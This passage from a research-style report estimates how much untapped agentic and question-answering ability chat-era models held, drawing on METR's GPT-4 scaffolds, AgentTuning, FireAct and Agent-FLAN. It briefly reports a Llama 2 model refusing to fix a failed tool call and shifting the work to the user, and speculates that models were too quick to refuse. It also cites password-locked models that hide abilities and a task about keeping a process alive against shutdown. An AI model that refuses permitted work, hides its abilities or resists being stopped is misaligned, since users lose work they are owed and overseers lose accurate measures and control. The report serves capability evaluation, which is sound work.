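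Some stored knowledge may be out of reach of any prompt. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared rankings of candidate answers based on three models' internal states with rankings based on their outputs. The internal rankings captured more knowledge, with an average relative gap of 40%. An evaluator can't turn all of that gap into a higher test score, because reading a model's internal states doesn't make it write the answer.

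The claim that chat-tuned models have little headroom on recall holds well for multiple-choice questions and fairly well for popular facts. It is weaker for obscure facts and reverse questions, where letting the model reason can add 10 to 20 points.

### Questions that need several steps

Chat-tuned models are not near their ceiling on hard reasoning questions. DeepSeek trained its V3 chat model and its reasoning model R1 from the same base. *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists GPQA Diamond scores of 59.1 for V3 and 71.5 for R1. That gap may understate the difference between chat training and reasoning-focused RL, because DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 partly on reasoning examples generated with an internal version of R1.

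For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the effect depends heavily on the question. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very hard expert questions from many fields, and HMMT is a maths contest.

| Benchmark | Quick mode | High reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| HLE, without tools | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
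| HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |

High reasoning added 62 points on the maths contest but only about 1 on factual recall. The quick mode only approximates a chat-tuned model, because DeepSeek gave it a context window of 8,000 tokens, against 384,000 for maximum reasoning, and trained the modes with different length penalties. A chat model with more room to write out its working might have done better.

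Whether these gains count as headroom depends on how much effort is allowed. Turning on reasoning takes little effort, but someone first had to train the model to reason. For Qwen3, the RL stage took only 170 steps and raised the score on AIME 2024, another maths contest, from 70.1 to 85.1. But that stage followed fine-tuning on long worked solutions, and each step involved many attempts at problems. An outside evaluator with only a chat-tuned model and a prompt couldn't have got the same result.

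A larger token budget can help even after a model has learned to reason. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, without tools, on 100 HLE questions that had no multiple-choice options. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on average, with wide variation between models.

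The gain was 15.5 points when the models received feedback on whether each submission was right, and 8.3 points when they didn't. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who doesn't already have the answers. But it is still a lenient measure, like pass@k, because a model could submit many answers and get credit if any was correct.

A larger token budget barely improved scores on HealthBench, where a grader scores replies in medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points to the average score, and all six models levelled off within the first 16,000. A model cannot run a test to check a medical reply, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work and little where feedback is weak or absent.

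The replies could still be better despite the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues found that a few resubmissions improved HealthBench results when they counted each model's best reply. But the models often followed a good reply with a worse one, so some of the headroom depended on stopping at the right time.

### Benchmarks with no room left

Scores on several of these tests are now too close to 100% to show whether models still have room to improve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model already scores 90.1 on MMLU with five examples, and errors in MMLU's official answers put some of the remaining 9.9 points out of reach.

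Scores on GPQA Diamond are close to the maximum too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 90.9 for that model, up from 89.9 for its predecessor, which is about 18 wrong answers out of 198 instead of 20. With so few questions, the standard error at this level is about 2 points, larger than the improvement. The same upgrade raised the score on Deep-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 54.4 to 74.2. The upgrade may have been aimed more at software than at science, but a 20-point improvement on GPQA was impossible because the predecessor was already within about 10 points of the maximum.

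The choice of benchmarks can bias a comparison of headroom between question answering and agentic tasks. If an evaluator measures question answering on MMLU and agentic work on a new benchmark where models score 30%, agentic tasks will appear to have more headroom however the models were trained. A fairer comparison would use questions on which models start from similarly low scores, such as those in HLE or SimpleQA-Verified, and allow the same effort on both kinds of task.

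## What else could explain the gap, and how would the evidence differ?

If a fair comparison still finds that modest effort raises agentic scores more than question-answering scores, format mismatch would explain the gap. But agentic tasks are also longer, their set-ups have more parts to adjust, and the model may lack some of the skills they need. Scores near 0% or 100% can also distort the comparison. Several of these explanations may be true at once, but each leads us to expect different results from the same experiments.

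### Errors compound over long tasks

The arithmetic of the thirty-step bug fix applies to any long task. With independent steps of reliability p and no recovery from mistakes, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that a small gain in p can therefore have a large effect on long tasks. For 50 steps:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

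0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

An evaluator who tested single steps would see an improvement of 4 points, from 95% to 99%. The same improvement raises the score on the whole task from 8% to 61%. The model has only gone from five mistakes per hundred steps to one, but the jump in the task score could easily be mistaken for evidence of a large hidden reserve.

This makes a large gain weaker evidence of a large reserve of unused capability. Format mismatch could still explain the gap, though, because practice in the format may have made each step more reliable.

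Real agents also undo some of their mistakes. If an agent immediately notices and reverses a share r of them, at no cost, its effective reliability per step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). Over 50 steps, that gives:

| Share of errors undone | Success at p = 0.95 | Success at p = 0.99 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 60.5% | 52.8 |
| 18.7% | 12.6% | 66.5% | 53.9 |
| 50% | 28.2% | 77.8% | 49.6 |
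| 80% | 60.5% | 90.5% | 30.0 |

The 18.7% comes from *ReflectPO* (2026), which reports how often a small open model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from its wrong steps on multi-turn tool tasks. Recovery at that rate adds little to an agent's success rate. But if an agent with 95% per-step reliability learned to undo four in five of its errors, it would gain as much as if its reliability rose to 99%. Training or a scaffold could raise scores a lot just by getting the model to check its work.

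Some errors can also be repaired before they make a run fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run that can be clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. With made-up but reasonable rates, increasing the chance of recovery at each contaminated step from 0 to 25% raises survival over 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

Steps also affect one another, contrary to the assumption that they don't. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. This needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Planting mistakes in a model's earlier replies lowered its later accuracy. Models that reasoned before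 answering didn't have this problem.

Errors bunch together in realistic tasks as well. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked the mistakes. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that difference probably comes from hard tasks, where wrong steps are common regardless of the previous step. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, these rates would make about 4.8% of steps wrong in the long run. About 22% of fifty-step runs would then have no mistakes, compared with 9% if errors were independent and equally common overall.

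After a first mistake, agents doing software tasks still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for agents doing general computer tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to failing tests and error messages, which catch mistakes that the agent's own reasoning misses.

Data on whole tasks also depart from the simple model. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, turning 50% into 25%. Ord withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), because a new analysis had found that every model's failure rate fell as a task went on. With the typical fitted value, doubling the length turns 50% into about 35%. This needn't conflict with the running-total experiment,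 since a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling average rate even if the rate on each task is constant or rising. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to check how much of the gap compounding explains. An evaluator runs the agent on each stage of a task from a clean starting point, multiplies the success rates and compares the product with the success rate on full runs. If compounding were the only cause, an agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time would make all four about 41% of the time. If it makes all four only 10% of the time, something besides compounding is lowering its success rate. In one comparison the paper cites, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt began from a correct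 repository, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

### Agents have more parts to tune

On a question test, an evaluator can adjust the prompt, the amount of reasoning and the number of attempts. An agent's set-up also includes the choice of tools, the syntax for editing files, how much of a long output reaches the model, what the scaffold drops when the context fills up, and when it ends the run. The default settings are unlikely to all suit a particular model. If four of them each lowered the score by a tenth, fixing all four would raise it by about half, since 1/0.9⁴ is 1.52. This would be true even for a model trained only on agentic tasks.

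However, some of the gain from tuning is luck. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a score near 40% has a standard error of up to 5 points. An evaluator who tries 20 equally good scaffolds and reports the score of the best one could overstate its true performance by as much as 10 points on average. Retesting that scaffold on new tasks would avoid this.

### The model may lack the skill

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines elicitation as training that increases the reliability of behaviours a model can already produce within a realistic budget, and creation as training that expands the range of behaviours it can produce within that budget.

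The size of a score increase is a poor guide to whether training added a new ability or made an existing behaviour more frequent. When RL penalises drift from the starting model, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the total to 1. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β is 0.1, successful responses become about 22,000 times more likely relative to failed ones. A model that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would now succeed 96% of the time, while one that succeeded once in a billion attempts would still succeed only about once in 45,000. On a leaderboard, the first change would look like a new ability, even though the starting model already succeeded occasionally.

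The distinction is less clear for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 50 independent steps about once in 70,000 attempts, so evaluators are unlikely to see it finish the task even though it can usually do each step.

A hidden skill and an absent one can also give the same score before training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that accuracy and the number of examples needed don't cleanly separate the two. They propose measuring how much general structure a model absorbs from its training data:

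EDL = Σ (loss on each example just before training on it − final test loss)

In the toy models, learning the answer format causes an early burst of improvement that is distinct from learning the skill. An evaluator should therefore train on several amounts of data and look at the whole curve, because a single before-and-after comparison can't show whether the early burst has ended.

### Percentage points mean less near 0 and 100

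Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of capability minus difficulty. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same improvement in capability adds fewer points to a very high or very low score. Log-odds correct for this. For a score s, written as a fraction, they are ln(s/(1 − s)). Each row below shows the same gain of 0.75 in log-odds:

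| Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 50% | 68% | 18 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

If the last row is a science quiz and the middle row is an agentic benchmark, the agentic gain looks more than three times as large as the quiz gain, although the two gains are equal on this scale. An evaluator should first rescale multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scores zero.

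Converting the gains to log-odds doesn't remove every difference. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash upgrade raised the score by 1 point on GPQA Diamond and 20 points on Deep-SWE, which are gains of 0.12 and 0.88 in log-odds. Noise on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions could account for a few tenths of that difference, but probably not all of it.

Log-odds don't correct for compounding either. Raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% adds 1.65 to the log-odds of success on a single step, but 2.91 on the fifty-step task.

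Log-odds is not the only valid scale, either. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, a survey of psychology research, that when an effect is larger in one group than another, a change of scale can often remove the difference. The exception is a crossover, where the effects go in opposite directions. If the same training raised agentic scores and lowered question scores, for instance, no rescaling could make the two effects equal.

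### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "very little" agent data means a few hundred trajectories. For a base model, a familiar format might be a document or terminal log like those in its pretraining data.

| Explanation | (a) Fine-tuning on very little agent data | (b) Base model in a familiar format | (c) pass@k before and after RL | (d) Scaffold gains on newer models | (e) Formats that training didn't cover |
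|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format mismatch | Large jump that soon levels off | Much better than in an unfamiliar format | Curves meet at moderate k | Shrink as agent training grows | Large drop, which a few examples repair |
| Compounding errors | Large jump on long tasks, small gain per step | No gain unless steps become more reliable | Curves meet, but only at very large k on long tasks | Shrink on old tasks, persist on longer ones | No drop if length and step reliability stay the same |
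| More parts to tune | Little beyond what a better scaffold would give | Some gain, as from any other setting | No clear prediction | Persist | Drop until someone tunes the scaffold |
| Missing skill | Little gain at first, more with more data | Poor in every format | Gap remains or widens | Small until training adds the skill | Small drop if training taught a general skill |
| Scores near 0% or 100% | Most points gained in mid-range | Scores near 0% hide any gain | Curves meet near 100% regardless | Shrink in points but not in log-odds | Drop looks small at either end |
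| **Does the test separate them?** | Mismatch from missing skill: yes. Mismatch from compounding: no | Mismatch from missing skill: yes, if the base model does well | Mismatch from missing skill: only partly | Mismatch from more parts: yes, at equal difficulty. Mismatch from compounding: no | Mismatch from compounding: yes. Mismatch from a narrow skill: only partly |

If a model improves a lot after training on very little data, it probably already had the skill. To attribute the improvement to format, researchers also need to look at which errors disappeared. Fewer malformed commands and premature submissions would fit a format mismatch, while fewer wrong diagnoses of the bug would suggest that the model had learned more than the format.

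The base-model test needs no further training, which makes a good result convincing. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the researchers may not have found a format that appeared in the model's training data.

Comparisons of pass@k are less decisive than they look. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) counts RL as expanding a model's capability if the model can now solve a problem that the earlier model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. But researchers can only test a finite number of attempts, and a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all of 64 attempts 53% of the time. A problem that the earlier model could solve, but rarely, can therefore look like one it couldn't solve at all. The paper also varies the number of tool-use rounds per attempt, because an agent allowed only one search per attempt can't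 use the result to choose a second search, however many attempts it gets.

Final scores also don't show where in a run the improvement occurred. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) let one model begin a task and another continue from the same point. If the pre-RL model can usually finish from positions the RL-trained model reached, its weakness is mainly in the early steps.

Shrinking gains from scaffolds are weak evidence for format mismatch, because compounding and scores near 100% would also produce them. Persistent gains are more informative. If a model with extensive agent training still improves a lot with a new scaffold, on tasks as hard for it as the old ones were for its predecessor, lack of practice is unlikely to be the main reason.

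The most direct test of mismatch is to change the format, for example by altering the syntax of the tool calls, while keeping the task, the number of steps and the feedback the same. Even then, a small loss of reliability per step could cause a large drop in success on long tasks. If the new syntax lowered reliability from 99% to 95% per step, success on a fifty-step task would fall from 61% to 8%, so researchers should also measure the drop on short tasks.

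## How much did chat-era models gain from a little agent training?

Researchers first tried to measure this in 2023 and 2024, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which newer models have since overtaken. Better prompts and tools raised GPT-4's score on one set of agent tasks by about 8 percentage points, though some of that gain could have been luck. Llama 2 often improved far more after training on a few hundred or a few thousand trajectories, but its largest gains were mostly on the kinds of task it was trained on.

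### METR's experiments with GPT-4

The evaluation group METR (2024) estimated how much more capable a model might become after its safety tests, for instance if someone stole it and kept improving it. METR ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in 12 families and compared the effect of OpenAI's post-training with the effect of METR's own work. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably came from a different base model.

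| Category | Task families, with number of tasks | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering and reasoning | GAIA assistant tasks (49); GPQA science questions, with web access (50); rough numerical estimates, without internet (38); finding the input that maximises an unknown function (14) | 61% |
| Coding and computer systems | Repairing servers (17); programming puzzles (9); building a web server (6); keeping a process alive while another program tries to stop it (4); copying a simple online game (3); using a voice-cloning service (2) | 36% |
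| Cybersecurity | Very easy hacking exercises (2) | 2% |
| AI research | Fine-tuning an image classifier (1) | 1% |

METR built four scaffolds. The basic one had a short prompt, read the model's actions from plain text and let the model run commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's chat format and function calling. The third added better prompts and tools for browsing, viewing images, editing files and structured reasoning. The fourth generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR made this reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the agent's own model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had stopped rising.

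METR's text gives scores for three of the six GPT-4 agents, and a chart shows the others. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Success rate | Points below 38% | Log-odds below 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, basic scaffold, prompt with example | 5% ± 2 | 33 | 2.45 |
| June 2023 version, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 | 8 | 0.36 |
| June 2023 version, all tools and reward model | 38% ± 6 | 0 | 0 |

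OpenAI's post-training accounts for 25 of the 33 points, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

The 33-point difference includes the effect of all of OpenAI's post-training, so it doesn't measure headroom at modest effort. METR also spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, and thought better results were likely. GPQA questions have four options, so if METR kept that format, a model that guessed randomly on GPQA and failed every other task would score about 5% overall. The base model also scored 5%, which suggests that it often failed to submit a valid answer, whatever it knew.

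The 8-point gain is a better measure of the headroom left in the June 2023 version, because an outside team achieved it through its own work. But the gain was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.5 to 16.5 points.

This version was also not purely chat-tuned, because OpenAI had released function calling with it. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model for agentic work, it isn't easy to improve its agentic ability dramatically. This counts against the idea that every model of the period had a lot of untapped agentic ability that was easy to bring out, but it leaves open whether models with less training for agentic work did.

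Two public agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct (which alternates written reasoning with actions), did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. The headroom would have been larger if measured from either of them.

METR chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult, and included some families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one of their tasks. This may have exaggerated the differences between agents at about that level. Other limits on the study probably made the 8 points too low. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, which offered supervised fine-tuning and probably changed only a small part of the model. It also didn't train the agent itself on human demonstrations. In a guide to its evaluation resources, METR judged that significantly better results were likely possible, especially with access to the weights.

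METR published only overall success rates, not the results for each task family that would have tested the headroom hypothesis directly. If the question-answering and reasoning families gained nothing, the others would have needed to gain about 20 points to raise the overall score by 8, which would strongly support the hypothesis. A gain of 8 points in every family would not support it at all. The categories are also imprecise, since many GAIA tasks need tools. If only GPQA and the numerical estimates gained nothing, the rest would have needed to gain about 12 points.

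### How to turn trajectories into training data

METR mostly changed the scaffolding around the model, while other groups fine-tuned the model itself. They usually had a stronger model attempt tasks, discarded the failed attempts, and trained a weaker model to imitate the successful ones.

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected tasks in six environments: a simulated household, an online shop, real websites, a knowledge graph, a computer's operating system and a database. GPT-4 made most of the attempts. Its prompt included one worked example, and it wrote down a thought before each action. The team began with 35,341 task instructions and kept 1,866 trajectories, which averaged 5.2 turns. In most environments, it kept only attempts with full marks, but for the website tasks, which were harder, it accepted attempts with at least two thirds of full marks. For some of the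 database trajectories, the team ran a query known to be correct, then had GPT-4 write reasoning that could have led to it.

Filtering the training trajectories made a large difference. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on filtered trajectories scored 1.96 overall on the practised tasks and 0.65 on new ones, compared with 1.34 and 0.47 when trained on unfiltered trajectories. The study's overall scores are weighted averages, scaled so that 1 is the mean across the models tested.

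*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) used a training set of 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories from a single task. The agent had a Google search tool and answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts.

In a trajectory u₁, a₁, …, uₙ, aₙ, each u is an instruction or a reply from the environment, and each a is what the model writes. Training usually minimises

−Σₜ log p(aₜ | u₁, a₁, …, uₜ)

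which leaves out the environment's replies. Learning to predict those as well was harmful in Singhal and colleagues' midtraining, but it made no consistent difference in *FireAct*. Two Llama models scored 26.0 and 34.6 without learning the replies, and 26.2 and 34.4 with them. The search tool's replies were short, which may be why.

Later work was more selective about which of the model's own tokens to train on. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) proposes trajectories that contain mistaken steps, reflections on them and corrections. The loss skips the mistaken steps, so the model learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, had GPT-4o pick out the most important steps, up to 30% of each trajectory, and trained a newer Llama model on those alone. On four unfamiliar environments,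 its average score was 27.2 before training, 36.2 after training on every step and 38.4 after training on the selected ones. The last difference is small, but training on the other 70% of the steps apparently added little.

### Gains on practised and unfamiliar tasks

*FireAct* is known for a 77% improvement on HotpotQA, which is the relative gain for the smallest Llama 2 model. The scores below are percentages of 500 questions answered exactly right, with standard errors of about 2 points. Before training, the models had worked examples in their prompts, so the baseline already includes some elicitation.

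| Model | Prompted | After 500 trajectories | Relative gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 | 26.2 | 77% | 11.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.2 | 34.4 | 62% | 13.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 22.2 | 27.8 | 25% | 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 | 25% | 7.8 |

GPT-4, prompted in the same way, scored 42.0. The researchers trained the Llama models by adjusting a small set of added weights. When they updated all of the 7B model's weights instead, it scored 30.2. GPT-3.5's gain is close to the 8 points by which METR raised GPT-4's score from a similar starting point, though the methods and tasks had little in common.

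These tasks were short, and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 agent took about three rounds of thought, action and reply per question, far fewer than in a thirty-step bug fix. The 7B model's new skill carried over mainly to similar questions. Its score rose from 11.2 to 35.2 on Bamboogle, which has such questions, but only from 33.2 to 34.0 on MMLU. On StrategyQA, where the answers are yes or no, it fell from 59.0 to 52.0.

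*AgentTuning* tested a wider range of tasks. It trained the chat versions of Llama 2 on a mix of one part agent trajectories to four parts ordinary conversations. "Before" and "after" in the table refer to this training.

| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 70B before | 70B after | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Practised* | | | | | |
| ALFWorld, household chores | 2.0 | 84.0 | 6.0 | 86.0 | 78.0 |
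| WebShop, online shopping | 4.4 | 63.6 | 1.5 | 64.9 | 58.6 |
| Operating system | 8.3 | 17.4 | 9.0 | 21.5 | 36.8 |
| *New* | | | | | |
| SciWorld, simulated experiments | 5.9 | 13.7 | 7.9 | 20.8 | 36.4 |
| MiniWoB++, simple computer tasks | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.7 | 60.7 | 69.4 |
| WebArena, realistic websites | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| HotpotQA | 22.6 | 22.3 | 37.5 | 41.6 | 52.1 |
| ReWOO, planning tool calls in advance | 48.3 | 50.9 | 55.1 | 66.0 | 79.7 |
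| Digital card game | 0.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| *General knowledge* | | | | | |
| MMLU | 48.0 | 48.7 | 62.1 | 59.5 | 86.4 |

The 70B model gained 60 points on MiniWoB++ and lost 2.6 on MMLU. Rescaling the scores would not change the fact that one rose and the other fell. This fits the headroom hypothesis, but the training targeted agentic tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how far the same effort could have raised MMLU.

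On new tasks, the 7B model barely improved except on MiniWoB++, SciWorld and the card game. The SciWorld gain did not reappear when Chen, Li and colleagues compared the trained 7B model with an untuned one in their own set-up, where the trained model scored 1.6 and the untuned one 7.2. The trained model also scored lower in BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a simple simulated world (0.5 against 23.0), but higher in a set of text adventure games (15.9 against 1.3).

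*Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) reported larger gains for the 7B model on unfamiliar tests. It used 24,703 examples, more than ten times as many as *AgentTuning*, and 93% of them came from ToolBench, a set of calls to online services.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | FireAct 7B | Agent-FLAN 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Eval, tool use | 27.4 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Agent-H, avoiding needless tool calls | 78.7 | 40.4 | 89.1 |
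| HotpotQA | 22.6 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| SciWorld | 5.9 | 6.8 | 20.0 |
| WebArena | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Average | 27.2 | 16.6 | 41.7 |

T-Eval accounts for just over half of Agent-FLAN's improvement, but so much of the training data was about tools that the test was not very new to the model. GPT-3.5 averaged 47.8 on the same five tests. Training on a single task improved the FireAct model in some ways but also narrowed it. It did worse overall than the untuned model and often tried to call tools when it didn't need them.

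### How much of the problem was format?

Many of Llama 2's failures were basic. On three of the tasks used in agent training, Zeng and colleagues found that the chat models often repeated themselves or issued invalid actions, and that agent training greatly reduced these errors. Once, when a function call returned an error, the 70B chat model refused to fix it and told the user to implement the function, which is typical of chat models. The researchers inferred that the models already had agent abilities and needed only training to activate them.

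Another of their experiments complicates that explanation. They trained the models on the conversations alone, on the agent trajectories alone, and on both. The conversations were records of people chatting with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are the overall scores on the six new tasks:

| Llama 2 model | Before | Conversations only | Agent trajectories only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
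| 13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 70B | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.40 |

For the two smaller models, training on conversations alone produced all or nearly all of the gain, while training on agent trajectories alone made them much worse. Only the 70B model gained substantially from adding agent data to the conversations, and conversations alone still accounted for about half of its total improvement. So Llama 2 had headroom on unfamiliar agent tasks, but much of the improvement came from better chat data. Lack of practice with agent tasks can't be the main reason the smaller models initially did poorly. Perhaps Meta's own chat training had made the models too quick to refuse, or had left them weak at following instructions.

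*Agent-FLAN* tried to separate format from reasoning. Chen, Liu and colleagues argued that ordinary agent data teaches both at once, and that a model learns the template quickly without learning to choose good actions. In their training curves, the loss on the formatted parts fell to about 0.04 while the loss on the content was still 0.54. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fixed template is easier to predict than free text, even for a model that has mastered both.

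Their solution was to rewrite most trajectories as ordinary dialogue. The model explains its next step, then gives the arguments for the tool call in reply to a short follow-up message, instead of writing a block with labels for the thought, the action and its input. A separate set of examples teaches the strict formats. The researchers also sorted the data by skill (reasoning, choosing a tool, filling in its arguments and following the format) so they could give more weight to the skills the model learned slowly.

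| Training data for Llama 2 7B | Millions of tokens | T-Eval | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent format | 19.2 | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| Rewritten as dialogue | 37.3 | 64.9 | 27.9 |
| Dialogue, half the reasoning data | 32.4 | 63.8 | 27.4 |
| Dialogue, half the format data | 28.4 | 65.9 | 27.5 |
| Dialogue, reweighted by skill | 18.1 | 66.3 | 28.5 |

Training on the data in its original format raised the model's T-Eval score by 34 points, from 27.4. Rewriting the data in a more familiar format added only about 3 points on each test. Halving the format examples raised the T-Eval score slightly, while halving the reasoning examples lowered it, which suggests that the model needed few examples to learn the format.

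### Do large gains from little data reveal latent ability?

A large gain from a few hundred examples suggests that the model already had most of the ability. Donoway and colleagues explain how this could work. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One worked example can show which kind of answer is wanted without teaching any arithmetic. If a model chooses among 1,024 equally likely ways to treat a task, and only one fits the example, that example removes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty.

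Experiments outside agentic tasks also show large gains from small interventions. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a few good demonstrations often fully recovered a hidden ability, and sometimes recovered others that the researchers had locked with different passwords. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. In many cases in *Bits That Count*, a single example unlocked a large share of a model's maximum performance.

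These results show that little data is often enough to elicit a latent ability. Inferring that an ability was latent because it took little data to appear also requires assuming that little data rarely teaches anything new. Whether that holds depends on how much there is to learn. Donoway and colleagues compare teaching to collecting coupons. If a task has n separate parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples to see them all, or about 519 for 100 parts. A set of 500 trajectories with several steps each could therefore cover a narrow task quite well.

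The largest gains are the weakest evidence of latent ability. *AgentTuning* included 336 household trajectories averaging 13.5 turns, or about 4,500 turns of practice in one simulated world. After training, a 7B model that had almost always failed there outperformed GPT-4. It could have learned the routines from those examples, so gains on unfamiliar tasks are better evidence.

The amount of data needed also differed between models. GPT-3.5 reached about 35 on HotpotQA with 100 trajectories and gained little after 200. The Llama models in *FireAct* couldn't learn the format from 200 and reached usable scores only at 500. The case for latent ability is therefore stronger for GPT-3.5 than for the Llama models. In *Agent-FLAN*, a quarter of the data brought most of the improvement on HotpotQA, but that was still about 6,000 examples.

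A further objection is that the trajectories came from stronger models than the ones trained on them, mainly GPT-4 in *AgentTuning* and *FireAct* and mainly ChatGPT in *Agent-FLAN*. The trajectories show what to search for, when to abandon a plan and how to recover from an error, as well as how to write a tool call. A weaker model could copy those strategies even if it couldn't have found them itself. Filtering adds more outside information, about which attempts worked.

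In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on only 29 reasoning examples from DeepSeek's R1 greatly improved a 32B Qwen model, but the 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse. All three had the same teacher, so the difference must lie in the students. The larger model may have had more latent ability, as the argument requires, or it may learn new things faster. The *AgentTuning* results are ambiguous in the same way, because its 70B model gained the most on new tasks.

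Training without a stronger teacher gives a cleaner test. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) had Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat attempt all 812 WebArena tasks. They dropped attempts that ended in an error, an unreadable action or an admission of failure, without checking whether the answers were correct. Of the 58 attempts left, about 43% were correct, compared with 7% of the full set. The researchers fine-tuned the model on steps from these attempts, and in some versions added synthetic examples it had generated for other websites.

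| Agent | WebArena success rate |
|---|---|
| Gives up immediately on every task | 4.7% |
| Qwen before training | 7.1% |
| Trained on its own filtered attempts | 8.9% |
| Trained on its own attempts and invented examples | 9.4% |
| Trained on invented examples only | 6.2% |
| Second round of training on its own attempts | 8.4% |

The best version solved 18 more tasks than the original, a gain of 2.2 points. This is consistent with latent ability, because no stronger model supplied the solutions. But the gain is small, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, and the model was tested on the same tasks it had attempted for training. A second round didn't help, since it produced more examples but a higher proportion were failures.

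The experiment doesn't rule out more untapped ability. The model had only 58 attempts to learn from, more than half of them wrong, and Patel and colleagues didn't use WebArena's answer checks to choose better ones. But stronger teacher models didn't do much better on this benchmark. *AgentTuning* added 3.2 points to the 70B Llama 2's score, and *Agent-FLAN* added 3.5 to the 7B model's. After a little agent training, every model still failed more than 90% of the time on the most realistic web tasks in these studies.

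## How was agent training scaled up from 2024 to 2026?

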